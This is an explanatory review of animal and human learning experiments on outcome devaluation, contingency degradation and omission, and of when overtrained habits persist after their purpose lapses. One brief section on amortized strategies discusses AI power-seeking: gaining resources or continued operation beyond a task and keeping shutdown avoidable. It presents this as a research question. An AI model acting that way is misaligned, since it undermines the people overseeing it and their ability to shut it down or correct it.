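# Outcome devaluation experiments and the persistence of habits after their purpose lapses

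## What devaluation and contingency tests measure

Psychologists who study learning use outcome devaluation to find out whether an animal or a person performs an action to get its outcome. In a typical experiment, a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, the experimenter gives the rat the same pellets, follows them with an injection that makes it sick, and repeats this until the rat stops eating them. The experimenter then returns the rat to the lever. If it now presses much less than before, it was presumably pressing to get the pellets. But some rats keep pressing about as fast as rats that still like the food, even though they would refuse a pellet if one dropped into the dish.

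There are several reasons a rat might keep pressing a lever after its food pellets have been made unpleasant. The sight of the lever in a familiar box may be enough to trigger pressing, regardless of the food. The rat may not yet have found out how unpleasant the pellets have become, or it may never have learned what the lever produced. All of these lead to the same behaviour during the test, so much of the method is designed to tell them apart.

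### Goal-directed actions and habits

A goal-directed action depends on what the animal expects it to produce and how much the animal wants that result now. A habit is a learned response that a situation triggers regardless of the outcome's current value or the link between response and outcome.

Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, explains the difference by the associations the rat has learned. In goal-directed pressing, the rat has associated the response with its outcome, so a change in how it values the pellet changes how much it presses the lever. In habitual pressing, it has associated the response with the surrounding stimuli. Each pellet strengthened that association during training, but the association holds no information about pellets, so a later change in their value doesn't affect pressing. Habits are useful because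 they leave working memory free for other things.

This notion of habit is narrower than the everyday one. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues, in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, note that health psychologists identify habits by asking people how automatic a behaviour feels, while skill researchers use speed. Many of these approaches lack a clear threshold at which an action becomes a habit. Devaluation researchers do have a criterion, but it is negative. They classify an action as a habit when it fails the tests for being goal-directed, and most of the difficulty in interpreting their experiments comes from defining habits this way.

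### The devaluation experiment

During initial training, the rat presses the lever and occasionally earns a pellet. Researchers don't reward every press because a rat that is always rewarded soon stops pressing when the rewards end, which would leave too few presses to count in the later test.

Devaluation comes next, while the rats have no access to the lever. If a rat fell ill while pressing, it might come to avoid the lever itself, and a drop in pressing would then not show what it knew about the outcome. In the common version of devaluation, which Bouton describes, a "paired" group eats the pellets and then receives an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the rats sick. An "unpaired" group gets the same pellets and injections, but on separate days. Both groups have eaten the pellets and been sick, but only the paired rats come to reject the pellets.

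In the last step, the extinction test, the rats can press again but no pellets arrive. If the paired rats press less than the unpaired ones, they must have combined two things they learned at different times, namely that pressing yields this pellet and that this pellet is now bad. If the two groups press equally, researchers conventionally call the response a habit.

Devaluation tests withhold the reward because a rat that earned the devalued food would learn during the test that pressing now produces something it dislikes. That experience could suppress a habit as well as a goal-directed action. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with an aversion to sucrose pellets pressed as much as rats without one in the extinction test, but they pressed less once presses earned pellets again. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019) report in *Hierarchical Action Control* that extensively trained actions in general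 adjust rapidly when the devalued food follows the response. The extinction test therefore measures only whether pressing persists without feedback.

The first report of the devaluation effect used a stricter control than the unpaired group. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave hungry rats one food for pressing and a second food for free. They then conditioned an aversion to the earned food in the experimental group and to the free food in the control group. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The rats averse to the earned food still pressed less than the controls, which general queasiness or a general loss of interest in eating cannot explain.

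Experimenters can lower the value of a reward through satiety as well as illness. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) used satiety in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*. Their mice worked for a chocolate or vanilla drink. Before one test, each mouse had 45 minutes of free access to the flavour it had been earning. Before another, it had the same access to the other flavour, which controlled for the effect of being full. Each test lasted ten minutes and gave no rewards. The researchers divided the presses on the devalued day by the total for both days, so a score of 0.5 means no sensitivity to devaluation. A mouse with 20 presses on the devalued day and 60 on the other would score 0.25. With human subjects, experimenters often just announce that an outcome will now cost points or money.

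### Contingency, degradation and omission

Devaluation changes how much the outcome is worth and leaves alone the question of whether the action causes it. Contingency tests do the reverse. The food stays as good as ever, but pressing stops being a way to get it. The standard measure, which appears in *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*, is a difference between two conditional probabilities:

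ΔP = P(reward | action) − P(reward | no action)

The first term is the chance of a reward when the subject acts, and the second is the chance when it does not. Experimenters usually divide the session into short periods, often one second long, and set the two chances separately.

*Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* used a task in which people could press a key as often as they liked. When the contingency was positive, a second with at least one press might pay out money with a probability of 0.6, while a second without a press never paid. Here ΔP = 0.6 − 0 = 0.6, so pressing is worthwhile. In other blocks, the contingency was negative, and only seconds without a press could pay. If the chance in those seconds were also 0.6, ΔP would be 0 − 0.6 = −0.6, and people would lose a chance of money by pressing.

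The case where ΔP is zero is the least intuitive. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats had a 0.05 chance of a pellet in any second in which they pressed. The experimenters then added free pellets, with a chance of 0.05 in any second without a press, so that ΔP = 0.05 − 0.05 = 0. Pressing produced food as often as before, but it no longer had an advantage over not pressing. A goal-directed animal should respond to this change, called contingency degradation, by pressing less.

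Free food might also reduce pressing because the rat is fuller or spends time eating. The same experiment controlled for this by using grain and chocolate pellets, each earned on its own lever in separate sessions. Only one kind also came free, and it came free in both sessions. If that was chocolate, pressing the chocolate lever no longer made chocolate more likely, but pressing the grain lever was still the only way to get grain, so ΔP for grain stayed at 0.05. The overall chance of getting a pellet of either kind was the same on both levers, whether or not the rat pressed. A rat that reduces its pressing more on the chocolate lever must therefore be keeping track of which action produces which food.

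An omission test makes ΔP negative. Manusky and colleagues delivered the drink automatically every 20 seconds, but any lever press reset the timer. A mouse that didn't press for the whole hour could collect about 180 rewards, while one that pressed at least once every 20 seconds would get none. Some of the decline in pressing might still come from the free deliveries alone. *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory* describes a control for this. Each press by one rat delayed its next pellet by 60 seconds, while a "yoked" partner received the same number of pellets at the same frequency in a box where the lever did nothing. If the first rat stops pressing sooner than its partner, the penalty for pressing is responsible.

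The two kinds of test measure slightly different abilities. In a devaluation test the animal must apply old knowledge to a new preference, without feedback during the test. In degradation and omission tests it must learn from experience that the relation between its action and the reward has changed, so an animal that keeps pressing may just be slow to notice. Manusky and colleagues therefore tested their mice again a day after the omission session, without rewards, to see what they had retained. Balleine and Dezfouli define an action as goal-directed only if it is sensitive both to changes in the outcome's value and to changes in the action's effect on the outcome. Requiring both makes sense because a conditioned reflex, such as salivating at a signal for food, often weakens when the food loses its value, even though the reflex never affected whether the food arrived. Watson and colleagues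 observe that most of the research nevertheless relies on devaluation alone.

### What a null result can mean

A drop in pressing after devaluation is hard to explain unless the animal knows what the action produces. The absence of a drop is much weaker evidence that the response is a habit. Balleine and Dezfouli complain that calling such a response a habit asserts the null hypothesis, because it treats a failure to find a difference between two groups as proof that there is none. Animal studies are often too small to rule out a modest difference. The length of the test also matters. The groups tend to differ most in the first minutes, and the gap closes as unrewarded pressing declines in both, so researchers who analyze only the session as a whole can miss an early difference.

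Even if the result is statistically sound, a subject that acts as much as before may not have a habit, because the devaluation may have failed. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence, pulling a chain and pressing a lever, for a sugar solution. Rats that fell ill straight after the sugar session later performed the second action less than rats that fell ill six hours afterwards, but they performed the first action just as often. That looks like a habit at the start of the sequence. In a second experiment, however, some of the rats tasted the sugar again before the test, and these rats performed the first action less. They had apparently needed to discover that the sugar was now unpleasant. Rescorla found a devaluation effect in other experiments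 without a second taste, so one isn't always needed, but the rats that did need it show how an incomplete devaluation can be mistaken for a habit.

The problem is worse with people. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) note that volunteers who have eaten their fill of a snack know that nobody will force them to eat more. Some may stop eating early for fear of looking greedy. The snack's average rating can fall significantly while some people still like it, and those people will then seem to be acting out of habit. The paper's own experiment instead made one outcome a monetary loss, which leaves less room for differences in appetite.

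A person who never learned which key earns which reward shows the same pattern, because they have no reason to press one key less when its reward loses value. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues checked for this after training and excluded the 16 of their 123 students whose answers suggested that they had not learned which picture went with which outcome. Confusion during the test and forgetting also produce this pattern. In all these cases the subject may be trying to act on its goals but doing so badly.

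Finally, the subject may want something other than the reward that the experimenter devalued. Volunteers might keep earning a snack to save it for later, because they think earning more counts as better performance, or because they prefer pressing a key to sitting idle. In *Kicking the habit*, De Houwer, Tanaka and colleagues conclude that these tests are valid only if they are sensitive enough and target the outcomes that might control the behaviour. De Houwer has applied this to a well-known finding that regular cinema-goers will eat stale popcorn at the cinema. Perhaps they eat it because popcorn of any quality completes the outing, which would make their behaviour goal-directed.

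The objection is serious, but it can go too far, since with enough ingenuity one can find a goal behind almost any behaviour. Watson and colleagues reply with the example of a driver who sets out at the weekend to visit a friend and ends up on the road to work, a trip that no hidden purpose explains. In the laboratory, a comparison group partly answers the objection. If briefly trained animals press less after a given devaluation and overtrained animals (those trained well past the point of learning the action) do not, a failed devaluation becomes a less likely explanation, because it should have affected both groups.

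### Amortized strategies and power-seeking

Habitual lever pressing is a simple example of an amortized strategy, which an agent worked out earlier through learning and now follows without repeating the reasoning. A chess player who has memorised an opening uses an amortized strategy, as does a program that looks up a cached value, a stored estimate of how good an action has been. Such a strategy can be elaborate, and it can respond to circumstances that came up in training. It saves effort because the agent does not reconsider whether it is still worth following, and for the same reason it may continue after it stops serving its purpose.

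Power-seeking in AI means gaining or keeping resources, access, influence or continued operation beyond what the assigned task requires. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* proves that, in many environments where an agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. The proof covers policies that are the best possible for their reward function, but a trained system may instead have learned to gather resources as a routine. If it learned to do this because it was useful, does it stop when it is no longer useful?

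## Overtrained rats and mice that keep pressing

In the first devaluation studies on lever-pressing rats, published between 1974 and 1980, psychologists made a food unpleasant, but the rats went on pressing for it as before. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, point out that all of these studies used interval schedules, in which a reward becomes available only after some time has passed. Adams and Dickinson reported the first devaluation effect in 1981, using a ratio schedule, in which each press has a fixed chance of producing food.

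Adams and Dickinson wanted to know whether a rat's learning includes any record of the reward, or whether the reward just strengthens the response. They ran two experiments in which rats worked for one food and received another for free. In one, the rats received the two foods on different days. In the other, the foods alternated strictly within each session, so a rat had to keep track of which one came from pressing. Devaluing the earned food reduced pressing in both experiments, which implies that the rats had a record of the reward.

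Adams (1982) then varied the amount of training. Rats that had earned 100 pellets before the illness treatment pressed less afterwards, while rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats with no aversion. This result, which psychologists call the overtraining effect, is the main experimental support for the everyday belief that doing something often enough turns it into a habit.

But besides having pressed more, a rat that has earned 500 pellets has eaten more of the food and spent more hours in the box than one that has earned 100, and it probably presses at a faster and steadier rate. Dickinson came to think that the steadiness was what mattered, partly because of the results he and his colleagues got when they compared reinforcement schedules.

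### Why the schedule matters

On a variable ratio schedule of 20, each press has a one in twenty chance of producing a pellet, however long ago the last pellet came. On a variable interval schedule of 60 seconds, a pellet becomes available after a wait that averages a minute, and the next press collects it. Presses during the wait earn nothing. Perez and Dickinson liken the interval schedule to feeding on nectar, which builds up again after an animal drains it. A ratio schedule is more like foraging where the food doesn't run out.

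If one group were simply trained on each schedule, the groups would earn rewards at different rates, so a difference in how they responded to devaluation might be caused by the schedule or just by the number of rewards. In *Food Restriction Level and Reinforcement Schedule Differentially Influence Behavior*, hungry mice on an interval schedule made 3.4 presses and earned 0.67 rewards a minute, while mice on a ratio schedule made 2.2 presses and earned only 0.12 rewards a minute.

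Dickinson and colleagues dealt with this in 1983 by yoking the groups. In one comparison, they gave each rat on a ratio schedule the same chance of a pellet per press as a partner on an interval schedule. In another, they gave rats on an interval schedule the same number of pellets per minute as partners on a ratio schedule. In both comparisons, devaluation reduced pressing only in the ratio-trained rats. In the second, the interval-trained rats had pressed more slowly for the same number of pellets, so each press was more likely to earn one, yet devaluation still did not reduce their pressing. A high chance of reward per press is evidently not what keeps an action goal-directed. Several other laboratories have since replicated the difference between schedules.

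Interval schedules reward waiting, because the longer a rat pauses, the more likely its next press is to produce a pellet. A 2010 experiment by Kosaki and Dickinson makes it unlikely that this is why such schedules favour habits. Some of the rats had two levers, one for grain pellets and one for a sugar solution, both on interval schedules. Others had one lever on the same kind of schedule and received the second food free. The schedules rewarded pausing equally in both groups, but only the rats with two levers pressed less for a devalued food. They did so even when tested with just one lever, so having a choice during training was enough.

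The other possibility has to do with how much a rat gains by working harder. Perez and Dickinson write the relation between the press rate B and the reward rate Y as:

Y = nB (ratio schedule)

Y = B / (tB + a) (interval schedule)

Here n is the chance that a press earns a pellet, t is the average wait before a reward becomes available, and a is a constant that varies between experiments. Researchers still debate the exact form of the second equation, but they agree that the curve flattens at high press rates. If t is one minute and a is 1, a rat that speeds up from 2 presses a minute to 20 raises its earnings from 0.67 pellets a minute to 0.95, but speeding up from 15 presses to 20 raises them only from 0.94 to 0.95. On a ratio schedule with n at 0.05, the same change from 15 to 20 presses would raise earnings by a third, from 0.75 pellets a minute to 1.

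Dickinson proposed in 1985 that this relation explains the effects of both overtraining and the schedule. On his account, a rat learns what pressing does by experiencing that it earns more when it presses more. A beginner presses at an uneven rate, so its earnings rise and fall with its effort, even on an interval schedule. After long practice it presses quickly and steadily, so it no longer experiences the variation that would show it the connection between pressing and earnings. The amount of training would then matter only because it evens out performance, and a schedule with a weak enough connection could produce a habit after brief training.

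The theory can also explain why rats with two levers stay goal-directed, because a rat that keeps switching between levers varies how fast it presses each one. But few experiments have directly tested whether losing this correlation creates habits, and a rival theory is that habits depend on how predictable the reward has become.

### Devaluation and omission in the same mice

Researchers studying habits in mice have often trained the goal-directed group on a ratio schedule and the habit group on an interval schedule, which makes it impossible to tell how much the amount of training contributes. Manusky and colleagues trained both groups on interval schedules and varied only how long they spent on the final schedule. They held each mouse's head still with a metal ring cemented to its skull. They wanted to show that mice develop habits with their heads held still, because researchers could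 then use a microscope to follow the same neurons from one day to the next.

Restricted access to water kept the mice at 85 to 90% of their normal weight, and they worked in daily one-hour sessions. At first, every press on the active lever produced a tone and a drink. This stage lasted until a mouse had pressed 50 times in a session on two consecutive days, which took about five days on average. All the mice then spent one day on a variable interval of 15 seconds. After that, the limited group had two days on a variable interval of 30 seconds and the overtrained group had seven, which gave the overtrained mice five more hours of practice.

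In the devaluation test, mice in the limited group pressed much less after drinking their fill of the flavour they had worked for than after drinking their fill of the other flavour. The overtrained mice pressed about equally on the two days. Across the 27 mice, the interaction between training and test day was strong (F = 29.57, p < 0.0001), so the study avoids the most common weakness of such experiments, which is relying only on a failure to find an effect in the overtrained group.

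There is also little sign that the devaluation worked less well in the overtrained mice. The groups drank similar amounts before the tests. Eight other mice preferred to drink the second flavour after 90 minutes with the first, which shows that mice can tell the two apart and tire of them separately. But the researchers did not report a similar choice test for the trained mice, so the evidence that the overtrained mice had tired of the flavour is indirect.

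After more practice on the 30-second schedule, the mice took the omission test, in which each press delayed the next drink. The limited group pressed less and collected the drinks. The overtrained group kept pressing and received significantly fewer drinks (p = 0.0002). A day later, in a ten-minute test without rewards, the overtrained mice still pressed more than the limited group. The overtrained mice had therefore kept pressing both when the reward had lost its value and when pressing delayed a reward they presumably still wanted.

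By then, the limited group had also practised beyond its original training, because every mouse returned to the 30-second schedule between tests until it pressed at 80% or more of its earlier rate. The extra sessions should have made the two groups more alike, but the limited group still adjusted to the omission schedule.

The omission result is harder to interpret than the devaluation result. The researchers compared how often the two groups pressed but didn't use yoked partners, so the overtrained mice may have been slow to learn that pressing delayed the drink, or slow to respond to drinks now coming without any pressing. An hour is also a short time to learn a new rule. After one session, mice that learned it at a third of the speed might look much like mice that couldn't learn it at all.

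### When pressing stops paying

Contingency experiments on rodents go back to Hammond (1980), who found that thirsty rats pressed less for water once the water was just as likely to come without a press. Researchers now use degradation schedules modeled on this experiment.

In 1998, Dickinson and colleagues varied the amount of training and compared rats on an omission schedule with rats that received food regardless of whether they pressed. After limited training, the omission schedule suppressed pressing more than free food did. After extended training, rats were less sensitive to the difference between the two schedules. These comparisons isolate the effect of the penalty for pressing, which the head-fixed mouse study could not do, and they support the same conclusion about overtraining.

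Ordinary rats do adjust to such changes when they have time. In *The Role of the Rat Medial Prefrontal Cortex in Adapting to Changes*, rats trained on a variable-interval schedule of 60 seconds pressed about 15 times a minute. Pressing then stopped affecting food delivery for some rats and began to prevent it for others. Rats with intact brains gradually stopped pressing in both cases.

In *Striatal Acetylcholine Dip-Rebound Is Induced by Direct-Pathway Neurons*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) followed this process for longer. They disconnected the lever for mice that had learned to press it for food, and delivered pellets at random about every 80 seconds. By the eighth day the mice pressed significantly less than on the first. They still visited the food tray as often as before and went there promptly when a pellet arrived, so they had not simply lost interest in food.

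The experiment shows that mice eventually stop pressing a useless lever, but the decline could have come from either habitual or goal-directed learning. Chen and colleagues never tested whether the mice had a habit before changing the schedule, and the earlier training had used ratio schedules, which tend to keep pressing goal-directed. Under the new schedule, a pellet followed a press only by coincidence, whereas Hammond's rats could still earn water by pressing. A habit should also weaken under the mice's schedule, because the reward that used to strengthen it no longer comes after the response.

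### Persistence without feedback and despite it

Most of the evidence for the overtraining effect comes from extinction tests, in which pressing delivers no reward and so gives the animal no sign that the reward has lost its value. These tests don't show whether the animal would keep pressing despite such a sign. It may stop quickly once pressing delivers the devalued reward.

Rats often respond less once an action produces the devalued outcome again, as *Stimulus control of habits* found, and Balleine and colleagues saw this change happen within a session. Their rats had not reduced the first action in a two-step sequence during the extinction test. When the sequence began to produce the devalued sugar again, they started at about the same rate as the control rats but soon responded less than them, within half an hour.

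The overtrained mice in the omission test are an example of the second kind, since they kept pressing for an hour even though it lost them drinks. The type of feedback probably matters. A rat that tastes something sickening has a vivid experience just after it presses, whereas a mouse on an omission schedule experiences only the absence of a drink that would otherwise have come within 20 seconds. To learn from this, the mouse has to pause long enough to find that drinks arrive without pressing, and an animal that presses steadily seldom pauses that long.

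This difficulty affects all omission tests to some extent, and it makes persistence partly self-sustaining because the animals most inclined to press are the least likely to discover that they could stop. The same is true of an animal on a degraded schedule if it presses so often that it rarely observes what happens when it doesn't.

### What brain lesions reveal

Experiments on the brain show that overtrained animals keep their knowledge of the outcome. If overtraining erased it, only new training should restore their sensitivity to devaluation. Most of these experiments concern the dorsolateral striatum, an area deep in the forebrain that receives extensive information about sensation and movement. In 2004, Yin, Knowlton and Balleine destroyed this area in rats, and the rats stayed sensitive to devaluation after training that produced habits in others. Because the damage was permanent,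 it could have prevented the habit from forming.

Manusky and colleagues removed that ambiguity by silencing the area only during the tests. They injected a virus that made neurons there produce an artificial receptor, and about half an hour before each test they gave the mice a drug that quietened those neurons by acting on the receptor. Control mice received the drug and a virus without the receptor. Overtrained control mice ignored devaluation, as before. Overtrained mice with a silenced dorsolateral striatum pressed less for the devalued flavour, and in the omission test they cut back their pressing and earned more drinks. They had learned in the same way and for as long as the controls, so they must have known what pressing produced, even though they did not act on this knowledge when the area was active.

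The experiment used 39 mice in four groups. Its control mice were also part of the comparison of 27 mice described earlier, so the two results are not independent evidence of the overtraining effect. The evidence that the silencing had an effect is stronger in the omission test than in the devaluation test, where the interaction on the devaluation score was only just significant (p = 0.048).

Coutureau and Killcross had found a similar effect in 2003 when they temporarily inactivated the infralimbic cortex, a region at the front of the brain, in overtrained rats. The rats became sensitive to devaluation again.

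Damage elsewhere can have the opposite effect. *The Role of the Rat Medial Prefrontal Cortex in Adapting to Changes* reports on rats with lesions of the medial prefrontal cortex, which includes the infralimbic cortex. These rats kept pressing at a high rate when pressing had no effect on food, but pressed less when it prevented food. An animal that passes an omission test, in which responding prevents reward, may therefore still persist with an action that has lost its purpose but carries no penalty.

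### Results that do not fit

Some overtrained rodents remain sensitive to devaluation. Rescorla and Colwill (1985) reported such a case in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*, three years after Adams's experiment, and researchers have found many more since.

Smeets, Minnaard and colleagues (2022), in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, expected rats to seek alcohol out of habit after enough practice. Their 47 rats pressed for alcohol in half-hour sessions four times a week, on a ratio schedule that required three presses on average. The researchers tested them after 50 sessions and again after at least 100, or roughly half a year of training. At each stage, the rats could drink alcohol freely for 45 minutes before one test and had a weak sugar solution before the other. They pressed far less after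 the alcohol than after the sugar solution, and the difference was about as large after 100 or more sessions as after 50.

A sedated rat might press less whether or not it still wants alcohol, which would make a habit look like a goal-directed action. Smeets and colleagues tried to rule this out by repeating the test with alcohol at half the strength, and pressing dropped by a similar amount. Some sedation could remain at that strength, but it is unlikely to account for an effect this large and consistent. Some rats became less sensitive to devaluation between the two tests and others became more sensitive, but the group as a whole showed no sign of forming a habit.

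The ratio schedule can't be the whole explanation. In *Ethanol Seeking by Long Evans Rats Is Not Always a Goal-Directed Behavior*, rats worked for a sugar solution with or without alcohol. After extended training, pairing the drink with illness had no detectable effect on pressing in an extinction test. This was true of a group on a ratio schedule as well as two groups on interval schedules. The two alcohol studies used different strains of rat and different ways of devaluing the drink, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time to find out which explains the disagreement.

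The way the lever is presented can also matter more than the amount of practice. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* describes ten rats that had constant access to a lever and earned sugar for every fifth press. These rats were sensitive to devaluation after 5, 22 and 43 sessions. Other rats, for which the lever was inserted to signal the start of each trial, quickly became insensitive. This kind of signal seems to encourage habits, but it doesn't always produce them. Smeets and colleagues also withdrew the levers after every reward and reinserted them for the next trial, and their rats stayed goal-directed for months.

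Interval schedules do not always produce habits either. In the 2025 study *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, rats alternated between schedules that differed in average wait and in food. They remained sensitive to devaluation after earning hundreds of rewards, which is consistent with the earlier finding that rats with two levers stay goal-directed.

The same study found that sensitivity to devaluation can be partial. After the experimenters devalued the rewards, the rats still pressed more in the part of the session where rewards had been frequent than in the part where they had been rare, though they took some account of the outcome in both. A test that classifies animals as either goal-directed or habitual would miss this. Perez and Dickinson's own theory adds the goal-directed and habitual influences together, so an animal can have a strong habit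 and still press less after devaluation.

Some results contradict the idea that animals begin with goal-directed actions. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, Iguchi, Lin and colleagues (2017) trained rats to press for pellets on an interval schedule averaging 60 seconds. They tested separate groups of 10 or 11 rats after 2, 8 and 16 sessions, then trained the last group further and tested it again after 31. Eating their fill of the pellets had no detectable effect on the rats' pressing after 2 or 8 sessions. It reduced pressing after 16 sessions, but again had no detectable effect after 31.

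The researchers then offered the rats their usual lever and one that had never produced a reward. Rats with two sessions of training pressed both without a clear preference, while rats with 31 sessions pressed the familiar lever almost exclusively. Iguchi and colleagues conclude that the early insensitivity was a kind of exploration rather than a habit, because the rats had not yet settled on a lever. If so, a devaluation test alone can't distinguish an animal that has stopped considering the outcome from one that has barely learned about it.

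The early result may have a simpler explanation. The groups pressed at similar rates when they were full of pellets, but when they had eaten ordinary chow instead, the rats with 16 sessions pressed most. The less experienced rats pressed relatively little even when they still wanted the pellets, so their pressing had less room to fall. The result after 31 sessions is also less certain than it looks, because it comes from ten rats in a three-minute test that they had already taken once. The effect of devaluation was not statistically significant, but it was not close to zero either.

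Small groups also weaken the evidence that the length of training doesn't matter. Nadel, Pawelko and colleagues (2020), in *Lesion of striatal patches disrupts habitual behaviors and increases behavioral variability*, gave mice 3, 5 or 7 days on a 60-second interval schedule and found that the length of training made no difference to how they responded to devaluation or omission. This seems to conflict with the results from the head-fixed mice, whose behaviour changed between two and seven days. But Nadel and colleagues had only 29 mice, spread over three lengths of training and two surgical treatments, so each group had about five mice and the study could easily have missed a real effect. The mice may also have formed habits before the third day, since all had already practised on a 30-second interval schedule.

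### How far overtraining produces habits

The overtraining effect is real but depends heavily on training conditions. It is most likely to appear when an animal has one lever, one reward and an interval schedule on which extra pressing earns little. Animals trained with several actions or rewards tend to stay goal-directed however long they practise, and those on a ratio schedule often do too. The number of sessions alone predicts the effect poorly, since some mice showed it after a week and some rats still did not after half a year.

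When habits do form, the animals still know enough to stop pressing. Silencing a small part of the brain is enough to make them act on that knowledge again, and in many cases a taste of the devalued food is enough too. Overtrained animals have more trouble stopping when the only sign of change is that they miss a reward they would have received by not pressing.

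## How predictability, surprise and context switch habits on and off

Long training does not always produce a habit, even with one lever, one food and an interval schedule. *Stimulus Control of Actions and Habits* (Thrailkill, Trask and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in Mark Bouton's laboratory at the University of Vermont in which rats learned to press a lever for pellets that were available only while a 30-second tone played. The pellets came on an interval schedule with an average wait of 30 seconds. The rats came to press 30 to 40 times a minute while the tone was on and at most 10 times a minute while it was off. After 4, 22 or 66 sessions, the researchers gave some rats an aversion to the pellets. However long they had trained, those rats pressed less in the extinction test than rats without the aversion.

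By the end of 66 sessions, a rat had earned about 1,054 pellets by pressing the lever. Bouton compares this with the roughly 360 pellets that are enough to produce a habit in the laboratory's usual procedure, where no tone plays and pressing earns pellets throughout a long session.

One explanation, from Dickinson's theory, is that a rat that presses during the tone and rests between tones should stay goal-directed because it keeps experiencing the link between pressing and earning pellets. But when Thrailkill and colleagues lengthened the tone to eight minutes, extended training did produce a habit, even though the rats still earned pellets only during the tone.

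### Reward in every signal or in half of them

Lengthening the tone had also made it lead to food more reliably. The rats got at least one pellet with every eight-minute tone. With the 30-second tone, the wait for a pellet was often longer than the tone, so about half of the tones ended without one.

The next experiment therefore kept the tone at 30 seconds and varied only how reliably it signaled food. One group could earn at least one pellet during every tone, and the other earned pellets during only half of the tones. Both groups earned the same number overall, because the second group could earn several pellets during a single tone. Devaluation had no detectable effect on the rats that earned food during every tone, but it reduced pressing in the rats that earned food during half of them.

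The laboratory found the same difference in 2021 with six-second tones and a schedule on which pellets became available ten times as fast. But when the signal was the insertion of the lever into the box, rats formed a habit whether pressing the lever produced pellets on every insertion or on half of them. Bouton suggests that an inserted lever is so noticeable that a few unrewarded trials do little to weaken it as a signal, but he says the laboratory doesn't fully understand the exception.

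A separate group at the University of New South Wales reproduced the main result within individual rats. In *Stimulus control of habits*, 23 rats learned to press one lever during one signal and a second lever during another, both for the same sugar pellets. In the last three of six sessions on interval schedules, the rats could still earn pellets every time one signal came on, but only half the time when the other did. Rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed as much as controls during the reliable signal, but less than controls during the unreliable one.

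The two levers were not fully matched in this design. The unreliable signal gave the rats fewer chances to earn pellets, and they didn't become as good at choosing its lever over the other one. They may have stayed goal-directed on that lever partly because they had learned less. This explanation is less likely for the Vermont experiment, where the number of pellets was matched. Still, the Australian rats formed a habit after six sessions with a reliable signal, whereas the first Vermont rats had not formed one after 66 sessions with an unreliable signal.

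### Paying less attention to a familiar action

Bouton proposes that rats stop attending to what they are doing once its result becomes predictable. He takes the idea from Pearce and Hall's theory of conditioning, in which an animal pays less attention to a cue as it gets better at predicting what follows. Experiments on rats and people support the theory for cues. For example, rats keep attending to a light that leads to food half the time, but not to one that always does. Bouton extends the theory to actions. On his account, a rat presses the lever without thinking of the food if the tone always brings food, but keeps monitoring its pressing if it is still unsure whether food will come.

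Mackintosh's rival theory makes the same prediction for a different reason. In his theory, animals attend to the best available predictor and ignore the others, so a tone that always brings food would draw attention away from the lever press. The theory also explains why ratio schedules tend to keep rats goal-directed. Pressing faster on these schedules reliably earns more, so pressing is worth attending to. Pearce and Hall's theory wrongly predicts that attention to pressing would fade on ratio schedules too.

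Alternatively, the rats may stop thinking about the food itself because it no longer surprises them. Bouton doubts this because the same should then happen when food follows a signal without the animal having to do anything, but responses to such signals remain sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training.

In the Vermont experiments, predictability was varied and attention was inferred from the result. *Sustaining temporal attention prevents habit expression during operant learning in rats* gives a reason to treat the two separately. On a fixed-interval schedule, food becomes available after the same wait every time, so it is more predictable than on a variable schedule. Yet rats on the fixed schedule are less likely to form habits. The study attributes this to the sustained attention needed to judge a fixed wait. When the researchers added cues that spared the rats this effort,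 without changing how predictable the food was, the rats developed a habit. This supports a role for attention, but it also means that predictable food alone is not enough to produce a habit.

### Unexpected food

If rats press out of habit because they have stopped paying attention, a surprise might make them goal-directed again. Bouton and colleagues tested this in 2020. They overtrained rats with either grain or sugar pellets, then gave half of them a single session in which pressing earned the other kind. The rest had an ordinary session. They then devalued the original food for some of the rats in each group. Devaluation reduced pressing in the rats that had received the unexpected food, but had no effect in the others.

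A surprise away from the lever could also disrupt the habit. In another experiment, the researchers overtrained rats and devalued their food as usual, then gave some of them an unfamiliar kind of pellet in their home cages for 30 minutes just before the test. Of the rats given these pellets, those with an aversion to the original food pressed less than those without. Fullness can't explain the difference, because both groups had eaten beforehand. Rats that weren't given the pellets pressed out of habit.

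Trask, Shipman and colleagues (2020), in *Some factors that restore goal-direction to a habitual behavior*, used the same idea to explain an earlier result. Rats had practised one response extensively in one box and, towards the end of that training, had begun learning a second response in another box. Devaluation unexpectedly reduced the extensively practised response as well as the new one. Trask and colleagues found that the old response was a habit if the rats never learned the second one, or learned it only after training on the first had finished. Even without a second response, free pellets in the other box, in sessions that alternated with the last training sessions, were enough to make the old response goal-directed.

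Inactivating the infralimbic cortex reduced the extensively practised response even though the rats were performing it as a goal-directed action. This complicates the brain evidence, because the region may matter for any well-practised behaviour, whether or not it is a habit.

### A change of surroundings

The Vermont researchers also moved rats to different boxes. In *Contextual Control Of Instrumental Actions And Habits Following Retroactive Interference*, Steinfeld (2019) used boxes with different floors and smells, such as vinegar or a menthol ointment, in separate rooms. Sixteen rats earned 90 pellets over three sessions in box A, which is normally too little training for a habit, and then 360 pellets over twelve sessions in box B. Steinfeld devalued the pellets in both boxes, so that the rats would reject them in either, and then tested the rats in both without rewards.

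In box A, rats with the aversion pressed less than the others (p = 0.034). In box B, the difference was not significant (p = 0.234). The same rats therefore seemed to be goal-directed in box A, where they had first learned to press, and to press out of habit in box B, where they had practised most.

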